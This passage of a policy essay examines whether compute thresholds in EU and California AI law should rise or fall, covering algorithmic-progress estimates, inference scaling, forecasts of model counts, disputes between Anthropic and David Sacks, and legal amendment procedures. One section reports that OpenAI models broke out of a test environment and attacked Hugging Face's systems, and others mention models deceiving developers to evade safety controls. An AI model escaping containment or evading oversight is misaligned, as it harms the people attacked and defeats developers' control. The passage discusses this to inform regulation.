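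2. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), list the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them.
3. Fit a line through each list to see how fast the minimum compute fell.

The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year. An average weighted toward the better-supported levels falls by a factor of 57, which the title rounds up to 60. Rates for individual levels range from about 2 to almost 30,000, and some lines rest on only two or three models. The author's best guess for the following year is a factor of 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

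As a check, the author compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, scored better and took roughly a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to about a 40-fold reduction per year. However, the newer model costs more to run because it writes many more tokens before it answers, so using it offsets part of the savings from training.

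Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who helped produce the estimate of 6, criticised the post in its comments. He first argued that the result depended on two models known for wasting compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. When the author removed both, the weighted average was 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew the objection. He still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune models to well-known tests and some test questions leak into training data. But he agreed that 3 was too low for this kind of progress.

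The predictions by MIRI's author and Shah ended up fairly close. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's author predicted that within a year the least compute needed to reach 65 would be about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentyfold fall. Shah predicted 3 × 10^23, about a thirteenfold fall. Checking these predictions requires scores on the 2025 version of the index, and MIRI's author expected its mix of tests to change.

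Two later publications give different rates. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter post by a researcher who worked on the earlier estimates, gives a best guess of 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The author calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists a guess of about 4 from Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and a figure of about 3 from a study of AI prices. The price study's agreement with the 2024 estimate is limited support for it, because the study measures the cost of running a model of a given quality, while a compute threshold concerns the compute used to train one.

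The Epoch AI post also makes a simpler comparison that relies less on statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scored much higher on the MMLU exam questions. The author estimates that this implies an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year. The evidence suggests that the compute needed for a given ability falls severalfold a year, but it is too weak to show whether the rate is closer to 3 or 20 times a year.

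### Catching up with old abilities and reaching new ones

The estimates differ partly because researchers measure different things. MIRI measures catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed for an ability falls after a model first reaches it. Frontier progress is how much improved methods raise the abilities of the best models when compute stays the same. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that better methods alone would add about 0.3 units of capability a year at the frontier, a little over half of the 0.55 units a year that the leading models actually gain.

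Catch-up can be faster because a company can train its model on outputs from the model it is chasing. It also knows that the goal is possible, and it may know something of how the leader got there. On the other hand, extra compute may add less and less to the best models, in which case even a modest improvement in methods would be worth a large multiple of compute at the frontier. The MIRI post leaves open how strong this effect is for practical tasks.

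The purpose of a threshold determines which rate matters. California's legislators need to know how quickly other developers catch up with the leaders, because a model that can help to kill fifty people is just as dangerous if ten other models can already do so. Under the EU's test, a smaller company that matches last year's leader is of less concern, so legislators need to know how much compute the current leaders use.

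This also bears on whether the data should include distilled models. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew to be distilled, to isolate the effect of a single training run. The MIRI post calls this unprincipled, since developers will normally use existing models to help train new ones. For a law about a fixed danger, including distilled models is the better choice, because a model with a dangerous ability is no safer for having learned it with less compute.

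### Gains that the operation count misses

Most of these estimates give little information about work done after pre-training, because developers seldom publish how much compute that work uses. The Epoch AI post reports that individual post-training techniques have usually improved models as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in compute would, a range that includes the roughly tenfold gain from early reasoning training.

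The EU's total includes the compute used for reinforcement learning, but not how much that training improves the model, so a model below 10^25 FLOP can still perform like one well above it. As developers use more compute for reinforcement learning, it will add more to the total, and the gap between measured compute and capability may narrow.

The count leaves out inference compute, which is spent when a model runs. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb for comparing it with training:

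effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, uses 10,000 times the usual compute on each question. The rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so the model would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP that uses the usual compute per question. A regulator who looked only at training compute would place it well below every systemic-risk or frontier threshold now in force.

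The rule's 0.7 summarises studies in which a tenfold increase in inference was often worth about 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. Many techniques stop helping after a certain point, so a user can't count on the rule holding if they run an old model for 100,000 times as long. Ord notes that companies were quickly raising those limits, and that OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. Inference also helps much more with some tasks than others. It helps most with work where someone can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, and with problems that take people a long time. Hacking seems to fit that description well.

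The MIRI post argues that the expense offers little protection, citing a study in which language models produced working software exploits for about $24 each. Shah replied that models are still far from catastrophic abilities, and that the cost of running them matters for the economically useful tasks they do now.

Adding inference compute to the legal total would be awkward because, as Ord points out, the present rules are meant to identify dangerous models, whereas the new total would depend on how each customer used the model. He suggests a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models post-trained to make good use of a lot of inference, though he concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an emerging view among researchers that training thresholds are still useful for a first screening but that governments also need rules for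 inference.

Inference can also happen during training. A company might have a model reason at length, keep its best answers and train the next model on them. The EU counts compute used to generate synthetic data, so this inference belongs in the training total. Ord thinks that if most of the growth in inference happens during training, it could allow pre-training runs to grow again. He also describes a less comfortable possibility, in which a company repeats the cycle many times and each model helps produce a stronger one, as DeepMind did with its Go program AlphaGo Zero.

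Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, leaves a bigger gap in the EU's compute count because the count omits the larger model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute.

This effect is limited because, according to the Epoch AI post, distillation lets a small model approach what a larger one can already do but doesn't give it abilities that no larger model has. An ability that first appears in a very large model would therefore first appear above a well-placed threshold. Distilled copies below the threshold would come later, and a regulator who had tested the original model would at least know what to look for.

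### Turning a yearly rate into an error

If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of g each year, a threshold that was right at the start is too high by a factor of g^t after t years. It is ten times too high after ln(10) / ln(g) years.

| Estimate | Yearly fall (g) | Range given | Years until ten times too high | Error after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, pre-training only | 3 | 1.8 to 5.3 | 2.1 | 9 times |
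| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 | 1.3 | 36 times |
| Epoch AI, 2026, one author's best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1.0 | 100 times |
| MIRI, 2025, median | 16 | 2 to 200, around a best guess of 20 | 0.83 | 256 times |
| MIRI, 2025, weighted average | 60 | as above | 0.56 | 3,600 times |

A threshold would become ten times too high in 3.3 years at the low end of the Epoch AI post's range of 2 to 50 times a year, and in seven months at the high end. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, 26 months ago. If 10^25 was the right number for some fixed ability then, it is now about 11 times too high at a rate of 3 times a year, and about 49 times too high at a rate of 6.

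The formula assumes the link shifts at a steady rate, but progress has been uneven. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared LSTMs, an older type of neural network, with transformers, the design behind today's language models. Replacing LSTMs with transformers accounted for 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, and the change from Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's accounted for most of the rest.

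Another assumption is that g is the same for small and large training runs. In the same experiments, the newer methods combined cut the compute needed by a factor of about 8 at 10^15 FLOP and perhaps 20 at 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 gives a factor of more than 20,000, or about 2.2 per year. So part of what looks like steady invention may come from companies running a few good ideas at ever larger scales. But the extension goes five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The Epoch AI post also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which larger scales can't explain. The post's author thinks better training data is the likelier cause.

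If gains depend on scale, one value of g cannot be right for thresholds as far apart as the EU's 10^23 and California's 10^26, and measurements from small models would be little help in estimating drift among the largest ones. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their 2025 method assumes gains do not depend on scale, because they lack the data to test this.

The formula also applies one rate to every developer. The researcher Parker Whitfill argues that ignoring the differences between companies could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high, and the Epoch AI post accepts this criticism. The formula doesn't account for compute used at inference, which could let a model below the threshold match the abilities of one above it on the day the law takes effect.

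For these reasons, the bottom row of the table is a poor basis for planning beyond a few months. A 3,600-fold error after two years would mean that an ability that needs 10^25 FLOP today would then need only 2.8 × 10^21, less than a hundredth of what DeepMind used to train Chinchilla. Nobody has observed a drop anything like that, and Ho and colleagues warned against this kind of extrapolation in 2024.

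A regulator could watch for changes in the rate. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models' capability grew by about 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by about 0.69 after it. These figures combine the effects of compute and better methods, so they don't measure g directly. In simulations with a moderate amount of noise, their detection method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations where nothing had changed, so an alarm is a reason to look more closely but is too unreliable to trigger an amendment by itself.

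### More models above the same line

While the compute needed for a fixed ability falls, developers keep training larger models. Training compute for notable models grew by a factor of about 4 to 5 each year over the decade to 2024. Even if the largest runs have grown little since, as the Epoch AI post suggests, other companies are reaching sizes that only the leaders once reached. The number of models above a fixed threshold therefore rises every year.

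In April 2025, Epoch AI counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP, six of them released in the previous two months. Only two were above 10^26. That same month, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning of the Centre for the Governance of AI forecast model counts in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. They projected the total compute available for AI, growing about 4.1-fold a year, and allocated 30% to 40% of it to training released models. They then divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

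| End of year | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 | Models above 10^27 | That year's models within ten times of the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) | 15 (7–35) |

These are median forecasts with 90% intervals. The last column counts only the models released in that year, and the others are running totals.

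The early checks were encouraging. The method gives 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, and the actual count was 24. The counts for 2020 to 2023 also fell within its intervals, though Kumar and Manning had fitted it to data from those years. If developers had kept up the early 2025 pace of about three models a month, the total would have reached roughly 55 by December, above the median forecast but well inside the interval. Later years are harder to check because leading companies disclose little about their compute.

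The counts are probably too low, because the database behind them includes only models that are notable in some way, such as being widely cited or expensive to train. They also differ from the number of models the law covers. Some counted models are available only in China, and some may not qualify as general-purpose. Conversely, a company that modifies someone else's model could take on duties of its own.

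The last column stays almost flat while the others climb. Kumar and Manning expect about 15 models a year to be trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest run. But close to 50 new models would pass 10^25 in 2028, most of them well behind the leaders. An office that examined all of them would spend most of its effort on models that were ordinary for their time.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on what legislators want it to cover. If they want to cover every model with a fixed ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), an advocacy paper that calls for the means to halt large training runs, suggests that regulators adjust the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less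 compute than the previous best. If legislators want to cover only the few largest models, the threshold has to rise as training runs grow.

If methods improve sixfold a year, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10^23 after two years to keep tracking a fixed ability. If the compute used for the largest models grows fourfold a year, the threshold would have to rise to 1.6 × 10^26 to keep tracking those models, which is more than 500 times the lower figure. A threshold left at 10^25 for those two years would miss a growing number of models with the original ability and cover a growing number that are no longer among the largest.

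## Should the number now go up or down?

In 2026, critics in Europe and the United States wanted to move compute thresholds in opposite directions. Critics in Europe thought the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP was out of date because too many models were about to pass it. In the United States, where state laws use 10^26, the AI company Anthropic argued for lowering the threshold to 10^25 because capable models were staying below 10^26.

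Both complaints could be justified, since a threshold has to fall over time to keep covering models of the same ability, but rise to keep covering only the largest training runs. But people in the two disputes also disagreed by a factor of ten or more about how much compute the best models take.

### Europe's figure from 2023

The EU's threshold of 10^25 dates from 2023. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, for the regulatory news service MLex, that tens of models were likely to pass it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the European Commission to update the figure, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The AI Act still contained this figure after it was amended in July 2026, a month before the Commission gained the power to fine developers.

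An update would presumably raise the number, since the complaint is that too many models exceed the current one. The Act's test also supports raising it, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones, and forecasts suggest that a growing share of the models above 10^25 will be well behind those.

Bertuzzi describes the dispute as an early test of how well adaptable regulation fits with legal predictability. Predictability is a weaker argument against raising a threshold than against lowering one, because a company that had prepared for the duties would no longer have to meet them. But if the threshold rose to 10^26, the Commission would lose information, since providers would no longer have to notify it of models between the old and new thresholds. To designate a dangerous model in that range, the Commission would first need another way to find out about it.

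### Anthropic's proposal to come down to 10^25

Anthropic called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it backed California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* on ITHome, a Chinese technology news site. That month it also published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of ideas for federal law. According to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, the framework would cover only companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

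In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had shared with members of Congress. A company spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The draft treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. As Baker Botts describes it, developers would have to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators would review each developer regularly and tell the department within 72 hours of finding an imminent danger.

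The draft combines a lower threshold with continuing outside review, which is more than Heim and Koessler wanted from a compute filter. If a harmless model crossed the threshold, its developer would face a much heavier burden than under a duty to notify.

To block a model above the compute threshold, the department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of serious harm through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. That harm would have to be more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

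Much of the early criticism came from people who wanted a tougher bill. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, from the newsletter thezvi, objected that the draft would override important state laws and offer little enforcement in return. It also quotes the commentator Charlie Bullock, who thought the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, partly because the draft gave regulators almost no power to write detailed rules. Without that power, Congress would probably have to pass another law to change the 10^25 threshold.

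Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered what he saw as the four main criticisms in a statement that thezvi reproduced. They concerned the override of state laws, the difficulty of blocking a model, the size of the harm required, and whether Anthropic had learned enough from the summer's incidents. None concerned the compute threshold. Cimino accepted that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" of harm, which Anthropic had copied from California law.

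### Sacks's objection

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the number on 17 October, asking on X whether 10^25 was still the frontier. He thought some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

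Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for federal legislation. It included evaluators embedded in AI companies and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Sacks replied that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP is about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that compliance costs would burden small companies more than rich ones, so rules written for the most advanced models could protect the companies that build them.

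Sacks would have a strong case if compute were the only test. If computation has kept getting cheaper at the rate Heim and Koessler cite, a training run of 10^25 operations that cost about $7 million in 2024 now costs about $3 million, which a well-funded startup can afford.

The revenue and spending test in Anthropic's June framework would resolve most of this if the bill keeps it. A startup with $50 million in revenue and a $100 million research budget could train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and still be exempt. Sacks's "eventually" is still partly right, because companies grow, but one that earns $500 million a year from AI can probably afford to test its models.

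Another reply, from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, is that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors. If so, a rival's model of the same ability may already be above 10^26 and subject to state law, while Anthropic's is below it and would be covered only if the threshold were lowered.

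McCandlish and Sacks are describing different models in the same range. Models between 10^25 and 10^26 probably include both strong ones from efficient developers and ordinary ones from less efficient developers, given the 41-fold efficiency gap that Mertens and colleagues measured. Lowering the threshold brings in both kinds. A revenue test then exempts small companies, including any that are very efficient.

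### How much compute do the leading models use?

On 4 December 2026, McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. AI companies usually keep such figures secret. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, includes the same statement and adds that many of the models used "considerably less". Jared Kaplan and McCandlish were the first two names on the 2020 scaling-law paper.

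McCandlish concluded that outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's compute and that much of the recent improvement had come from better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up further as AI systems do more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little. ITHome reports that he thinks compute still matters, but that regulation should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

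The statement deserves some weight, because McCandlish concedes that releasing the figure puts the company at a competitive disadvantage. But it helps the bill that Anthropic is promoting, and nobody outside the company has checked it. Anthropic gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how it counted.

The statement covers only "most" models, so it may leave out the most important ones. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from hardware and prices, commented on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. Nesov had earlier guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, but after the disclosure he halved his estimate of the chips they needed.

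The total also depends on how operations are counted. backslashN reports a later clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other post-training, but the number format matters too. Chips can do arithmetic on 16-bit numbers or, faster and less precisely, on 8-bit numbers. Nesov notes that older Nvidia chips perform about twice as many operations per second in the 8-bit format, and that Nvidia's new Rubin chips perform 4.4 times as many. If a run on the older chips comes to 8 × 10^25 operations in the 16-bit format, the same chips running for the same time in the 8-bit format would perform about 1.6 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold.

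Distillation could also make the figures look low. Nesov suspects that one Opus model learned partly from Mythos. If he is right, a count that follows the EU's method would leave out the compute used for Mythos, and a company without a model like Mythos might need more compute than the Opus model's total to train an equally capable model.

McCandlish's figure and Sacks's can both be true, since the largest runs at some companies may be near 10^27 while most of the models Anthropic sells are below 10^26. Outside estimates have also been too high before, as the figure of almost 4 × 10^27 for GPT-4.5 probably was. If outsiders have overestimated other models too, forecasts of the number of models above 10^26 will be too high. Mondaq's *California's Landmark AI Law Demands Transparency From Leading AI Developers* cites a projection of about 30 such models by the start of 2027.

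The factual disagreement matters even to people who agree on what a threshold is for. Suppose the EU wanted its threshold at a tenth of the compute of the leading models:

- If the leading models use 10^27 FLOP, as Sacks says, the threshold should be 10^26, ten times the present figure.
- If they use 5 × 10^25, which would fit McCandlish's statement, it should be 5 × 10^24, half the present figure.

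The disclosure also matters to the European dispute. If the Commission raised its threshold to 10^26, most of that year's Claude models would fall below it, including some that advanced the frontier, which is the kind of model the Act's test describes.

backslashN saw a further consequence, for proposals to limit AI by international agreement. Some of these rely on inspectors watching every computing facility large enough to train a dangerous model, and that becomes harder if dangerous models need less compute than expected. Nesov answered that it depends on where the dangerous abilities begin. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. On those guesses, matching it would still take about 10^26 FLOP.

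### Would a lower line have caught the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. California's law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. McCandlish uses the case to argue for a lower threshold, saying that relying on 10^26 alone had left the incident outside the rules.

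In California, a developer must report an incident only if it involves a frontier model, which depends on the model's compute, and counts as a "critical safety incident", which depends mostly on the incident's consequences. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the events that qualify, including unauthorised access to a model's weights (its parameters), loss of control that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its own developer to get around safety controls.

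The second condition offers a simpler explanation for why the law did not apply. Nobody died in the attack, and Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes the gap in California's reporting to the law's high bar for harm. McCandlish's explanation can be right only if the OpenAI models involved used no more than 10^26 FLOP. He says Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data, so the claim needs support from someone who can. The claim also fits badly with Sacks's figure of 10^27 for leading models.

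If the harm condition kept the attack from being reported, a similar attack would still go unreported even if California cut its compute threshold to 10^25. Anthropic's draft bill would change both the compute threshold and the harm condition. It would also require a report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems.

California's proposals directly address the second condition. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including reports on a range of incidents in which developers lose control of a model. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. According to the governor's summary, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, expand incident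 reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The recommendations are not binding and need the legislature's approval.

These powers make it more important to settle which developers the law covers, and accounts differ. The Governor of California refers to standards for "all AI developers", while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026), relaying the Anadolu news agency, refers to major developers of advanced models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's policy for years.

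### What a scaling law could not settle

Publishing every developer's compute under the same accounting rules would settle some of this disagreement, because Sacks and McCandlish could no longer start from figures that differ by a factor of ten. A better scaling law might not settle the rest.

A related proposal from OpenAI shows one difficulty. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss is the quantity that scaling laws predict best. Kaplan welcomed the idea as a contribution but objected that loss ignores reinforcement learning. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) gives the figures he used, which include scores on a capability index that Anthropic adapted from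 Epoch AI's:

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. So even a regulator who could predict loss perfectly would rank the two models in the wrong order. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability tests after training and direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

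Suppose, though, that someone found a formula that predicted every model's abilities exactly from its developer's methods and compute. Take three imaginary models:

- Model A, from the largest company, used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and can carry out serious cyberattacks.
- Model B, from a very efficient company, used 4 × 10^25 and can do the same.
- Model C, from a startup, used 6 × 10^25 and is mediocre.

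No threshold catches A and B while leaving out C, because C used more compute than B. A threshold of 10^26 misses B, and a threshold of 10^25 burdens C. With the formula, legislators would know exactly what they give up at each threshold, but they would still have to decide whether missing B is worse than burdening C.

The parties to the 2026 disputes answer that differently because they want the line to do different jobs:

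| Who | Number | Leading models' compute | Purpose of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU critics of the 2023 figure | An update, presumably higher | Tens of models about to pass 10^25 | Picking out the most advanced models |
| Sacks | Opposes 10^25 | About 10^27 | Confining duties to true frontier companies |
| Anthropic | 10^25, for large developers | Most 2026 Claude models under 10^26 | Catching capable models however efficiently developers train them |
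| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Not stated | Preventing large-scale deaths and damage |

Ziosi says SB 53 is also meant to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. That would favour a low threshold with light duties, since regulators learn little about models that nobody has to report. Sacks's concern about cost favours a high threshold when the duties are heavy. The two aims conflict only if one threshold has to serve both. A law could instead require notification at 10^25 and reserve outside review for larger models or larger companies.

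For a law concerned with a fixed danger, like California's, the case for lowering the threshold is stronger. Even if methods improve only about threefold a year, the slowest of the main estimates, a tenfold cut makes up for only about two years of progress. The EU's number is harder to judge because its test follows the most advanced models, and whether the threshold should rise depends on compute totals that companies rarely publish. The Commission is better placed than any American state to learn those totals, because any developer that sells a model above 10^25 FLOP in Europe must send it the estimate and the counting method. For those models, the AI Office should be able to check what McCandlish said.

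## Who may change the number, and by what procedure?

If the compute totals that developers report to the European Commission showed that 10^25 FLOP was the wrong threshold, the Commission could replace it without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments objected. A California official with the same evidence could only report to the state legislature.

The revision lag is the time from a shift in the relation between compute and capability to the day an amended threshold applies. The legal procedure is its last part, and begins only after someone has noticed the shift and worked out a better number. When methods improve quickly, the procedure alone is long enough to make a threshold outdated. If the compute needed for an ability falls threefold a year, a threshold that was right when an official proposed it will be about 1.4 times the correct level after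 four months and three times after a year. If the compute falls sixfold a year, those figures are 1.8 and six.

### The Commission's power to amend

Parliament and the Council of member-state ministers pass most EU laws together, on a proposal from the Commission. In the AI Act, they gave the Commission a continuing power to change the threshold by delegated act, a measure that amends part of a law as that law permits. Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to amend them, so the legislators expected the relation between compute and capability to change over time.

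The Digital Omnibus, the law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, left this power alone. The consolidated text from the European Commission marks the passages that the omnibus changed, and Article 51 has no marks. The omnibus did rewrite parts of Article 97, which sets the procedure, but only to add two unrelated powers. Readers can compare the old and new wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Delegation of Power and Committee Procedure*. A change to the threshold goes through these steps:

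1. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts named by each member state. It usually also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. If both tell the Commission early that they will not object, the wait ends.
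4. If neither has objected, the Commission publishes the act and it enters into force.

Once the draft is finished, this takes about four months, or seven if either institution asks for more time. It could take less than two months if both waive their objections. Parliament and the Council could have chosen a shorter period. Their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives them only two months, extendable by two, to object to some changes to machinery safety rules.

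Objecting to a delegated act is difficult. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council, which takes well over half of the member states. Neither institution can rewrite the act. If the Commission proposed 10^26 and Parliament preferred 3 × 10^25, Parliament could only accept the Commission's number or reject it and keep 10^25.

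The power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and then renews automatically for another five, unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. The Commission must report on the power by about November 2028, nine months before the first five years end. Parliament or the Council can revoke the power at any time, but any change the Commission had already made to the threshold would stay in force.

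Article 51(3) leaves it unclear whether anyone could force the Commission to act. The word "shall" makes amendment a duty, but only when a change is necessary, and the Commission is the first to judge that. The closest precedent is *Sweden v Commission* (2015), in which the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to adopt delegated acts with scientific criteria for identifying chemicals that interfere with hormones. A 2012 law had required it to do so by December 2013. Article 51(3) has no deadline, so a government that brought a similar case over the compute threshold would have to prove that the number no longer reflected the state of the art, and the Commission holds much of the evidence.

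### What the Commission may not change

Article 290 allows the Commission to change only the "non-essential" elements of a law. In *Parliament v Council* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice explained that choices that require a political judgement between competing interests are essential and belong to the legislature. The Council had adopted rules for patrols at sea under a power to fill in details of the EU's border code. The rules let border guards seize ships and take the people on board to a particular place. The Court annulled them because they interfered too much with people's rights and states' powers to count as details.

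Changing the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would probably be lawful, because the Act's test would still be high-impact capabilities. The threshold only determines which providers have to argue that their models don't meet that test. A threshold too high for any model to reach would be harder to defend, because it would effectively remove a presumption that Parliament and the Council chose to create.

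The Commission's power also has limits if compute stops being a good measure. It can amend the thresholds and "supplement" benchmarks and indicators, which suggests it can add a capability test alongside compute, but it is less clear whether it could replace compute. The wording is also untidy, since Article 51(3) refers to thresholds in paragraphs 1 and 2, but only paragraph 2 contains a number.

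The EU's lower threshold, 10^23, is much easier to change. It appears in the Commission's guidelines, not the Act, so the Commission can revise it without giving Parliament or the Council a chance to object. The guidelines are also not binding in the way the Act is.

Anything beyond these powers requires an amending law. National parliaments normally have eight weeks to examine a proposal before the Council can adopt it, and the European Parliament and the Council then have to agree on a text. The omnibus took a little over eight months from proposal to entry into force.

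### Advice to the California legislature

Under *SB 53*, California's Department of Technology must assess recent evidence by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It then recommends to the legislature whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model" (which contains the 10^26 threshold), "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" (which contains the revenue test). The state's online register of such reports lists deadlines up to 2039 under the heading *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

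The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the legislature must adopt any update, but still credits the review with making the definitions adaptable. That seems generous, since the legislature doesn't have to vote on the recommendations or even respond to them.

Under SB 53, the department must also consult companies, academics, open-source developers and government bodies, and consider thresholds in federal law and international standards. It should prefer simple definitions that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. These criteria are close to the practical advantages that Heim and Koessler claim for compute, so the department has a reason to keep a compute threshold even if it changes the number. It must also follow any federal definition as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow. If Congress adopted the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's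 draft bill and left California's law in place, the department would probably have to recommend 10^25 too.

Suppose the department recommends a lower number on 1 January 2027. A legislator could introduce a bill that month, both houses could pass it by September, and the governor could sign it. Most California laws take effect on the following 1 January, so the new threshold would apply from the start of 2028. By the end of 2028, the evidence behind it would be at least two years old. If the compute needed for an ability fell threefold each year, the threshold would by then be nine times too high, even if the department's number had been exactly right when it was recommended.

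The legislature can move faster with an urgency statute, which takes effect as soon as it becomes law but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. A committee normally can't consider a bill until 30 days after its introduction, so this route takes at least a month unless three-quarters of a house votes to waive the wait.

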